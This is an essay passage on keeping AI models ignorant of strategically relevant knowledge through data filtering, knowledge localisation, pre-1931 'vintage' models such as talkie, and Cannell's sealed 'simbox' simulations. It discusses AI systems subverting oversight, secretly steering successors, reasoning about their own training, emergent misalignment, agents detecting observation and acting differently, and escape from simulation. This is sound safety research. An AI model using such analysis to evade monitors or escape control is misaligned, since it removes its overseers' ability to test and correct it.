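In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that could tolerate missed examples. They note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter must either discard useful text or let through some text on the subject it is meant to remove.

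Their method, knowledge localisation, keeps all the text but tries to store the forget domain in one small part of the network. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then worked like this:

1. When an article had a biology label, the whole network made predictions but training changed only the reserved part.
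2. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learned to manage without it.
3. The remaining articles had no definite label, and training could change the whole network.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose an unlabelled article about a gardener includes a paragraph on photosynthesis. A filter would let the article through, and the whole model would learn from that paragraph. With localisation, the reserved part already encodes some information about plants, so it contributes more to predicting the paragraph and learns more from it. When the researchers set that part's weights to zero, they also delete what it learned from the paragraph.

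Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak was smaller in larger models. Measurements of the training updates partly confirmed the explanation, since the reserved part changed much more in response to Spanish than to English. But the rest of the network changed by similar amounts for both, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little leaked.

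On Wikipedia, a model trained with the method knew less biology than filtered models with the same level of general knowledge, whether the filter removed only the biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, the same as after the stricter filter, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

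The largest of these models had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not what it could do. They expect it to use biology supplied in a prompt, as other filtered models do. One advantage is that a single training run gives two models, because the developer can keep a copy with the reserved part intact for trusted users.

### What developers filter

Filtering is now a common part of developers' plans against misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists it as one of five current practices against the use of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But outsiders often can't tell how much filtering a given company does. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material, but none explained exactly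 what it had removed or how well this had worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reported that developers' descriptions of their models still often left out the amount of data filtered.

In one published experiment, Anthropic used a classifier to remove text related to weapons from training data and trained new models on the rest. Scores on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where random guessing would give 25 per cent. The filtering removed about a third of the models' advantage over guessing without otherwise making them less capable.

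Some developers filter much less. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, released in November. The company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the pretraining text, but deferred filtering for particular kinds of harm.

One reason for restraint is that the unwanted skill may be close to a valuable one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as an example, because a model that programs well is worth a lot to its developer and can also help with cyberattacks. O'Brien hopes to find out whether a filter can remove knowledge of hacking without harming ordinary programming ability. Such a filter would be useful for safety because many plans for controlling AI agents depend on computer security. O'Brien thinks filtering out hacking could be difficult, but had expected the same of biology.

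### Subjects without clear edges

Text about biology and medicine is fairly easy to find because these fields have their own journals, textbooks and vocabulary. Strategically relevant knowledge is much more scattered. To keep a model from learning how people deceive one another, a filter would have to catch court reports, detective stories, poker guides and accounts of footballers who pretend to shoot. A keyword list long enough to do that would remove much of what people have written, and a model trained on the rest would be close to Hubinger's STEM AI.

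Attempts to filter out bad behaviour have also had less encouraging results. Models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents, such as how to grow a particular virus, but not for tendencies that don't depend on exact knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

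Strategically relevant knowledge includes both precise facts and general ideas. A filter could probably remove details of how a certain company monitors its agents, but a model could learn almost anywhere that people monitor machines they don't trust.

### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published experiment on filtering text about AI, *Alignment Pretraining*, for a different reason. They suspected that language models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave, so they used a keyword list to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter was meant to leave basic knowledge of AI in place, but the list flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data, slightly more than the keyword list for biological threats.

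The researchers trained models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and gave them choices between two actions. In one scenario, for example, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the filtered model 31 per cent. On a separate set of questions, the rates were 40 and 22 per cent.

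Adding text worked better than removing it. When Tice and colleagues kept the original data and added invented documents about AI systems that behave well, making up about 1 per cent of the total, the rates fell to 9 and 6 per cent. The difference persisted after the models received the usual training to be helpful and safe. For a developer who mainly wants good behaviour, this is a strong argument against filtering. But the added documents describe an AI that could deceive people or avoid shutdown and explain why it chose not to, so they may improve a model's behaviour while giving it more of the knowledge that a narrow system is supposed to lack.

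The experiment did not measure situational awareness. The filtered model may have had as much information about its own situation but made different choices, and the prompts identified it as an AI assistant.

A later project comes closer to testing strategic ignorance. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, trained models on data that excluded text about how to subvert oversight and how to defend against subversion. The models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This suggests that a filter can separate at least one part of strategically relevant knowledge from that general knowledge. It does not show that the models would be worse at subverting oversight, because a capable model might work out some of the missing facts.

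Tice, writing as Cam in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (2026), proposes that AI companies filter out details of specific training tasks, safety tests and oversight methods. The post cites a report by Apollo Research that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training might shape its later behaviour. If a model knew less about how its developers train and test it, such reasoning would be less useful, and the developers would have a better chance of catching it misbehaving. Tice is confident that the filtering would help somewhat, but says the case for it rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion and expect their results to carry over.

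Filtering out a subject also has drawbacks. A model trained on no text about how AI systems cheat in training may be worse at recognising when it is cheating and, like a STEM AI, less useful for safety research. A developer could keep a second model, trained on unfiltered data, for that research.

Information in the prompt is a harder problem here than for biology. A model that answers questions about history may never come across a paper on viruses, but a coding agent at an AI company could easily open a file that describes how the company monitors its agents. It could then use the file just as the *Deep Ignorance* models used the abstracts. To keep such an agent ignorant, the company would have to filter what the agent reads at work as well as its training data.

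## Language models that know only the past

A cutoff date is much simpler to apply than a filter for strategically relevant knowledge, which is too scattered to catch easily. A model trained only on text from before 1931 should have learned nothing about the internet or AI companies, without anyone having to list forbidden words. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such a model a vintage language model in *Introducing talkie*, and credit the phrase to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

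Researchers build these models to study history, forecasting and how well language models handle material absent from their training data, rather than to improve safety. Still, the work comes close to a fair comparison between a broadly trained model and a narrower but otherwise similar one. STEM AI still lacks such a comparison.

Training a model only on text from before a certain date removes only part of what it would need to work against people. If the cutoff is 1930, the text can't explain how a server works or how to train a neural network. But it would include many novels, newspapers and legal cases that show how people lie, bargain and get rid of employees they don't trust. The cutoff also removes useful knowledge. In 1930 chemists still disagreed about whether enzymes were proteins, so the model would be little help to the enzyme company.

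### Talkie and its modern twin

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Its makers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works published up to then. They knew of no larger vintage model.

For comparison, Talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on web text. The two models did about equally well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge and on average across the standard tests. Some of that comparison is unfair, because a model whose knowledge stops at 1930 can't work out the answer to a question about a film made in 1994. When the developers dropped the questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap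 roughly halved.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to narrow what a model knows without damaging its ability to think. But neither twin reasons very well. Levine and colleagues described their next model as being at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so talkie is presumably weaker than GPT-3. They hoped to release the new model in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their page still described it as forthcoming.

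The supply of old text also limits how capable vintage models can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is weak by the standards of late 2026. Developers who wanted a vintage model that could do research would need to train it on something else as well, such as the formal proofs used to train theorem provers.

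### Bad scans and unfamiliar prose

Talkie's training text differs from its twin's in quality as well as period. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page talkie was trained on had to be scanned and then converted to text by software. Older conversion software makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4", and much of the surrounding page is even harder to read.

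To measure the effect of transcription errors, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. A model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple rules for cleaning up common errors raised this to about 70 per cent. Transcription errors may therefore explain much of Talkie's lower scores, and the researchers suspect that the mix of subjects in old publications also contributes. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, which gives the model knowledge it is meant to lack. The team is building its own transcriber for historical print.

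Another problem is that the tests are written in modern English. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues measured the effect of this in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only scenes that would have been familiar before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern language model rewrite them in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

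The table includes GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model, and two ordinary models, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Original test | Familiar scenes only | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
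| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern subjects made little difference, but changing the style had a large effect. Talkie was 16 points behind Qwen on the original test and less than 2 points behind on the rewritten one. The vintage models didn't get worse on the rewritten test, as they should have if the rewriting had simply spoiled some questions. Much of what looked like poor common sense was probably unfamiliarity with modern English.

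HellaSwag needs little reasoning, however. TypewriterLM got 27.9 per cent right on the harder part of a test of school science, talkie 35.6 and Qwen 51.6. Guessing again scores about 25 per cent. Some of the gap between the models may also be due to style and to science that came after the cutoffs, but Luo and colleagues didn't rewrite this test.

A fairer way to compare the twins might be to ask both about talkie's own period. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions set between 1831 and 1930, based on sources such as diaries, trial records and textbooks. One of their scoring methods checked whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie scored 44.0 per cent and its modern twin 34.1 per cent. When the task was to fill in a missing phrase or sentence, they scored 39.5 and 18.2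 per cent.

Talkie had some advantages here unrelated to reasoning. Some of the wrong answers were wrong only because they sounded too modern. Underwood and colleagues took many of their questions from a collection of digitised library books, and talkie's makers drew on the work of the organisation behind that collection, so talkie may well have been trained on some of the sources. A check for memorised passages covered four modern models but not talkie. When models had to write their own answers, the vintage ones could not match commercial models, which are generally much more capable.

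### Learning Python from a few examples

Programming is a cleaner test of whether a model can learn something new, because nobody wrote Python before 1931. The nearest thing in print was Ada Lovelace's 1843 description of how Charles Babbage's unbuilt mechanical computer could calculate a series of numbers. Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, then a problem from a standard programming test. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

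The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Their performance improved with size, but slowly. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a function already in the prompt.

The most impressive of these answers involves a cipher. The prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. The encoder works like this:

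1. It numbers the letters from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*.
2. It adds 5 to each number.
3. If the result is 26 or more, it subtracts 26, so that the alphabet wraps round.
4. It turns the numbers back into letters.

The letters of "lazy" have the numbers 11, 0, 25 and 24. Adding 5 gives 16, 5, 30 and 29. The last two wrap round to 4 and 3, so the coded word is "qfed". To decode it, a program subtracts 5 and wraps round in the other direction. Talkie copied the encoder and changed only the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign.

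The answer is weak evidence that talkie understood the problem. The line that talkie copied contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that flipped one of them at random would be right a third of the time, and talkie had 100 attempts. Levine and colleagues think the answer suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, since the idea was available to talkie. Julius Caesar used a cipher of the same kind, and the prompt described what the new function should do.

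The comparison with web-trained models is also hard to interpret, because the web is full of code. It shows how much a model gains from training on programs, but little about which model learns better from examples. A more informative comparison would use an otherwise identical model trained on modern text with all the code removed.

Talkie was much worse at using Python examples than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were at using biology abstracts, but its task was harder. Those models only had to find an answer in a short text, whereas talkie had to infer the rules of a formal language from a few samples, without having read about the kind of machine that runs it. Talkie stayed ignorant of programming despite the examples mainly because it is a poor learner, so a better vintage model would probably learn programming from them more quickly.

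### Rediscovering later ideas

A strong enough reasoner might work out some missing knowledge without any examples. The writer Robin Sloan tried a simple version of this. In the late 1930s Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits correspond to the logic George Boole developed in the nineteenth century. A lamp wired through two switches in a row lights only when the first *and* the second are closed, while a lamp wired through two switches side by side lights when the first *or* the second is closed. Digital computers depend on this correspondence, and both Boole's logic and the behavior of circuits were described in print long before 1930.

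In Sloan (2026), *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, talkie was asked whether circuits might correspond in any way to Boole's logic. It answered "I think not" and added that logic cannot be illustrated with examples from electricity. Sloan points out that this isn't a fair test, because talkie was not trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A single question also shows very little about what a model could do with coaching.

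Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test, which is to see whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla made an early attempt at something similar in a project called Machina Mirabilis, which tested whether GPT-1900, a model trained on no text later than 1900, could rediscover modern physics.

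GPT-1900 is probably too weak for such a test to mean much. It scored 23.9 per cent on the harder school science questions, slightly below chance. Luo and colleagues also point out that it learned to converse from answers written by modern language models. If it said something promising about relativity, the idea might have come from those answers.

Success at rediscovery would be a mixed result for narrow AI. It would show that a model can reason well without having read about the modern world. But a model that could derive relativity from the physics of 1900 could presumably also infer a fair amount about the computer it runs on from a few error messages. Developers who want a model that reasons like a human but stays ignorant of the modern world would need it to make the first kind of inference and not the second, and a cutoff date does not favour either one.

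### What leaks across the date

Talkie contains some information about events after 1930. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of the laws he signed, but got some of their dates wrong. It also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

This happened even though its makers had used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases. Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a modern document, or when an old book has a new introduction or footnotes. Talkie's predictions give little hint of these leaks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, talkie considered a second world war unlikely. Talkie also predicted that in 2026 steamships would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 crossed the Atlantic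 in about five. A model can evidently absorb a fact and still answer a related question as if it had never seen it, so a few well-chosen questions are a poor way to establish what a model doesn't know.

Modern influence can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues avoided existing chat data and made their first set of questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the answers Claude rated higher. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this training, a smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a web article.

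Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule to train TypewriterLM. Each training answer could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. They then tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events, some from before each model's cutoff and some from after it. In the strict version of the test, a model had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. In the relaxed version, it only had to give the information.

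| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, better of two chat versions | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

TypewriterLM failed the strict test on about 94 per cent of events from before its cutoff, so its low pass rate on later events is weak evidence that its training text left them out. Talkie recalled more of the earlier events and passed the strict test on none of the later ones, yet it can name who was president in 1936.

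TypewriterLM, a language model with a 1913 cutoff, learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the way libraries catalogue periodicals. The catalogue may give only the year in which a journal began, so the 1965 volume of a journal founded in 1880 can be dated 1880 and get into the training data.

Old Chinese books are even harder to date because many digital collections record only a dynasty. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model meant to know only texts composed before 1840. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and so mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, the resulting model continued with the next one, which came into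 use only after 1840.

Liu then had a language model classify the books from their titles and opening text, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. A search for other signs of later writing still found at least four books that were probably too recent, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

Liu also tested the new model itself by measuring the probability it assigned to accounts of events from different years. This is a common test for vintage models, since a model should assign lower probability to text about things it was not trained on. Compared with a modern model, it rated accounts of events after 1840 as considerably less probable than accounts of events before 1820. But the probability fell gradually from the late eighteenth century, with no sudden drop at 1840. Part of the reason is that officials did not compile the court records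 for 1821 to 1850 until 1856, so the training text left them out. When Liu trained two smaller models, one with later court records and one without, their results differed for events from the 1820s onward. A cutoff applies to when people wrote something down, which may be long after it happened. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the later material known to be in its training text.

A developer who relied on a cutoff to keep a model from learning about computers would have to check the training text carefully, because testing the finished model could miss a leak of text from after the cutoff. A few leaked pages about Roosevelt are harmless, but a few pages on how computers work might help a good reasoner make sense of the rest.

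Talkie also seems to have little information about its own situation. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, David Duvenaud, one of its makers, said that as far as the team could tell it was not yet smart enough to work out its own cutoff date. A more capable model would have plenty of clues, such as a user asking who was president in 1936, which implies that 1936 has passed.

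### Misbehaviour without the modern world

Training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, asserting that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. The effect also occurs in models not previously trained as assistants.

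According to news reports in October 2026, researchers had reproduced emergent misalignment and an effect called subliminal learning in talkie. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) had demonstrated the second effect using a "teacher" model with a preference for owls. The teacher generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. A developer who wants an ignorant model therefore has reason to be cautious about training it on another model's output, because reading that output may not reveal everything the student will pick up.

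One explanation for emergent misalignment is that models are trained on a great deal of text about hostile AI, so a little bad training leads them to imitate a character they have already learned. Tice and colleagues suspected something similar when they filtered such text out of their training data. Talkie's training data contains much less of it, but probably some, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill nearly every human being, appeared in English in 1923. The data also includes many stories of swindlers, poisoners and tyrants. If talkie generalises from one kind of harm to others, it may be drawing on these older accounts of bad characters, in which case a model would not need modern stories about AI to generalise in this way.

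This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, whose filtered model misbehaved less often but still misbehaved sometimes. The evidence from talkie is limited because leaked documents and Claude's ratings gave the model some contact with the modern world. Emergent misalignment also starts with training a model on bad examples, so it doesn't show how often a vintage model would turn out badly after ordinary training.

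Ignorance would still limit the damage a misaligned talkie could do. It would lack the knowledge to copy itself to another server, because its training text describes almost nothing like a server. But that text includes thousands of accounts of how to flatter, frighten and cheat people, and the people who talk to it are much like the people in those accounts. An earlier cutoff would not help with this, because much older texts describe deception too.

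## Human-like minds raised in a sealed simulation

A vintage language model learns about people from old books, then talks to people living today. The engineer Jake Cannell proposed withholding modern knowledge more strictly, by raising AI agents in a simulated world that has no computers. The agents can learn everything about one another, but they don't know that their world is a program or that anyone is watching it. This proposal combines full human reasoning with a restricted world more plainly than any other proposal for narrowing an AI.

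Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, calls such a world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. Developers test AI designs by raising agents in it, watching how they treat one another, and keeping the designs whose agents turn out both clever and kind. They then train a new agent of the best design in the real world, with access to human knowledge. The simulated agents' ignorance therefore has to last only as long as the test. After that, people's safety depends on how well the test predicted the behaviour of an agent raised very differently.

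### How the agents learn to care

Cannell expected advanced AI to work much like a brain and to get most of its character from how it grows up. His design copies what he takes to be evolution's way of producing kindness:

1. A young agent starts with a drive for empowerment, meaning control over its own future. This gives it a reason to explore and learn skills before it has any other goal.
2. It lives among other agents and has to predict what they will do, so it learns what they want.
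3. A crude built-in detector finds the part of the agent's network that has come to represent those wants. Cannell compares this to a newborn's face detector, which responds to little more than a smiley face but is good enough to locate the finer face recognition that develops later.
4. The design connects other agents' wants to the agent's own goals, so that by adulthood it acts for their benefit.

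An agent that becomes altruistic too early may learn badly, but if this happens too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish.

Human judges score the agents in situations where their choices greatly affect others. The hardest test comes at the end of a simulated history, when one agent has gained enough magical power to rule the world. It can either die to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or keep its own power forever, to everyone else's detriment. Developers can also copy the losing agents out of the simulation, show them several finished worlds and ask which they would choose to live in.

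The agents never see their scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. But the developers use the scores to choose between designs, and over many rounds this could favour designs whose agents merely look kind. Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) raises a related worry. Some human altruism is a display that wins approval, so an agent with human-like altruism might persuade people it was making the right choices for them when it wasn't. For example, the reviewer wonders whether such an agent would press people to copy their minds onto a computer before they were satisfied that the copy was faithful.

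### Magic without a last judgement

The simulated world has to keep the idea of computing from the agents but still let designers see how inventive they are. Cannell proposes replacing technology with magic. Agents would have a practical reason to work out how spells combine, and designers could include a spell as destructive as a nuclear weapon to see which agents use it.

It may be hard to design magic that is rich enough to test invention but can't be used to build computers. Cannell suggests that a simbox of middling complexity might resemble the game *Minecraft*. Players have built working computers in it from redstone, a material that carries signals that can switch other signals on and off. Any magic in which one spell can trigger or block another allows the same kind of switching. Designers could forbid such combinations, but the magic would then be a poorer test of invention.

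Cannell worries more about religion. If the agents believe that a god will reward good behaviour after death, they have a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges can't tell what they really care about. He notes that human societies have repeatedly arrived at such beliefs. He prefers worlds without divine judgement, and takes some hope from Confucianism, which puts little emphasis on an afterlife. Failing that, the gods could judge people on something unrelated to kindness. The Aztecs, for instance, believed that one paradise was reserved for people killed by lightning, drowning or certain diseases.

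Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, recommends nearly the reverse. He notes that some AI models follow safety rules only under supervision, and he cites research showing that psychopathic people behave less antisocially when they believe they are constantly monitored and certain to face consequences. He proposes giving AI systems a similar belief. Whatever its merits as a safeguard, this would ruin Cannell's test, because a selfish agent with this belief would act like a kind one.

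Someone also has to write the histories, languages and beliefs of these worlds. Cannell expected language models to help, and his simplest simbox is a text adventure that a language model narrates. But a model trained on the web has learned about computers, and modern ideas could slip into its narration, much as later facts slipped into talkie's training text. Bayesian Investor asks how much fiction security-minded people would have to write to fill many rich worlds safely.

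### The cost of a society

Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network needs about 10 terabytes of memory for what it has learned, plus 10 to 100 gigabytes for what it is thinking at the moment. A developer with 1,000 processors of 80 gigabytes each would have 80 terabytes in total, enough for about eight separate minds. If the minds shared one 10-terabyte store of knowledge and skills, the remaining 70 terabytes would be enough for at least 700 of them.

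However, 700 agents with nearly the same mind would hardly form a society. Cannell suggests placing 100 copies in 100 separate worlds and letting them pool what they learn. Each copy would learn almost 100 times faster than it could from its own experience alone, and he speculates that memories from the other worlds might reach it as dreams. An observant agent might start to wonder why it learns so fast and where its dreams come from.

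Bayesian Investor thinks that a small village would reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that developers need a much larger population to see how an agent treats outsiders. An agent in a small, poor world may be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world seems to contain whole planets, the agent may overload the simulation by trying to exploit them, and the reviewer expects the simulation to shut down at that point. On balance, the reviewer expects the whole approach to fail, either because it costs too much to compete or because developers release agents after too little testing.

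A reader of the review objected that the computing cost is trivial beside the problem of getting human-like minds at all, which the reader thought would require uploading real people. That objection looks less convincing now. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) used a language model to run 25 characters in a simulated town, where they spread news and organised a party. But the model had been trained on text about the modern world, including computer simulations. Cannell doubted in 2022 that such models would lead to human-level AI, and thought it "profoundly unwise" to give an untested system the internet. Developers have since done so routinely, which means anyone filling a simbox would have to train its agents from scratch.

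Simboxes also raise a moral objection, because running one means deliberately creating human-like minds, putting them in a harsh world and letting some of them kill others. This comes close to what Bostrom called mindcrime. Cannell proposes to reduce or fake the agents' pain where possible and to store every agent that might matter morally, so that people can revive it later. He estimates that storage would cost roughly $100 a year per mind at 2022 prices.

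### Suspicion is easier than escape

Cannell argues that the agents would find it harder than we would to discover that they live in a simulation. They would have no words for computing, and their senses would suit the physics of their own world. High intelligence would not make up for this. If Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Pythagoras or Plato, but he would more likely have been a farmer.

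This is a good argument that the agents wouldn't escape, since escaping would require detailed knowledge of the machine and the people outside. But an agent can spoil the test if it merely suspects that someone is watching, and people have had such suspicions without computers. Cannell concedes that Plato and the Gnostics, an ancient religious movement, vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world. In 1641 Descartes imagined a demon that deceived all his senses.

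The agents may also have better reason than Descartes did to suspect that their world isn't real. The simulation saves computing power by working out fine detail only where an agent is looking, so a careful agent might find small inconsistencies when it returns to a place. The designers also steer agents into moral dilemmas, which may start to look too neat. Bayesian Investor thinks agents would learn less from such oddities than some critics suppose, because people can't tell a real stock market from a fake one without experience of real ones, and an agent with limited computing power would do little better.

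The general objection is that an AI could infer that it is in a simulation and behave differently there. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research* described this objection as a consensus. The same discussion includes the view that finding a way to test and improve alignment methods is still a hugely important problem. Cannell's case rests on that need. Engineers test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and he thinks it would be reckless to test a powerful AI for the first time in the real world.

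### What three frames of video reveal

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that such ignorance would not last. In the story, a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 sees some stars change brightness one night, in a pattern that turns out to be a coded picture from outside the universe. People spend the years before the next message working out what kind of physics could produce such a picture. They conclude that they live in a simulation run by much slower beings. They eventually learn to act in the outer world, after half a billion years that last only three days for the beings outside.

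Yudkowsky claimed that a perfect reasoner watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely. He accepted that data limits what anyone can learn, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he thought human scientists come nowhere near this limit.

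Few of the bits in three webcam frames depend on gravity, and most repeat the same background. A frame with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel takes up about 7.4 million bits, so three take up 22 million. For comparison, 33 bits are enough to pick out one person from everyone alive.

Suppose the picture shows a scene one metre high, so each row of pixels covers about 2 millimetres, and the camera takes 30 frames a second. The apple can be in any of 480 rows, so its height in each frame gives at most 9 bits of information. The first two heights give only its position and speed. In the third frame, gravity puts it about five rows lower than steady motion would. Rounding each position to the nearest row can change that figure by up to two rows, so the viewer learns the apple's acceleration only to within about 40 per cent.

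The difference between Einstein's and Newton's predictions is far smaller, roughly one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. Over these frames, it changes the apple's position by less than the width of an atom. Even if this difference were measured perfectly, slightly stronger or weaker gravity could explain it. The apple's motion therefore provides essentially no bits of evidence favouring either theory.

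The blogger titotal made this kind of reply in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), arguing that far simpler explanations fit the same frames. A reasoner that favours short explanations halves a theory's starting weight for each extra bit needed to state it. If general relativity needed 100 more bits than Newton's theory, it would start with about 10³⁰ times less weight, and the frames would not change that ratio. Yudkowsky could answer that he said only that the theory would be under consideration, but a reasoner that tried explanations in order of length would have to consider about 10³⁰ times as many to reach it, which no real computer could do.

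The rest of the picture contains other clues, such as a bent blade of grass, which Yudkowsky suggested might be enough. The way light falls on the grass also depends on a lot of physics. An agent in a simbox would see far more than three frames. At 30 frames a second, it would see nearly a billion in a year. With that much data, its makers can keep it ignorant of the outside world only by ensuring that what it sees doesn't depend on that world. The result of Rosas and colleagues implies that, if the makers succeed, the agent could not learn from observation what kind of machine runs its world.

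Yudkowsky's scientists also think tens of billions of times faster than the aliens, whereas Cannell expected early agents to run at roughly human speed. In a footnote, Cannell accepts that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime, but he thinks this would take about as much computation as a whole human civilisation and that the developers would notice. This defence of a simbox is reasonable for agents of about human ability, but it does not apply to much faster ones.

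### Inference from scattered hints

Experiments show that language models can infer a hidden fact from weak clues spread across their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities. No document identified City 50337. When asked afterwards, the models could often identify it as Paris, and could answer questions such as what people eat there.

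One distance places the city on a circle, a second from another place leaves at most two points, and a third normally decides between them. The models answered without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again, so training had already combined the distances. In other experiments, models trained only on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures.

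Deleting every sentence that states a fact may not keep a model from learning it, because the fact's consequences may remain elsewhere in the training data. However, the models had already learned about Paris and its location, so they only had to match a new label to a place they had learned about, whereas an agent in a simbox would have to invent the concept of a computer.

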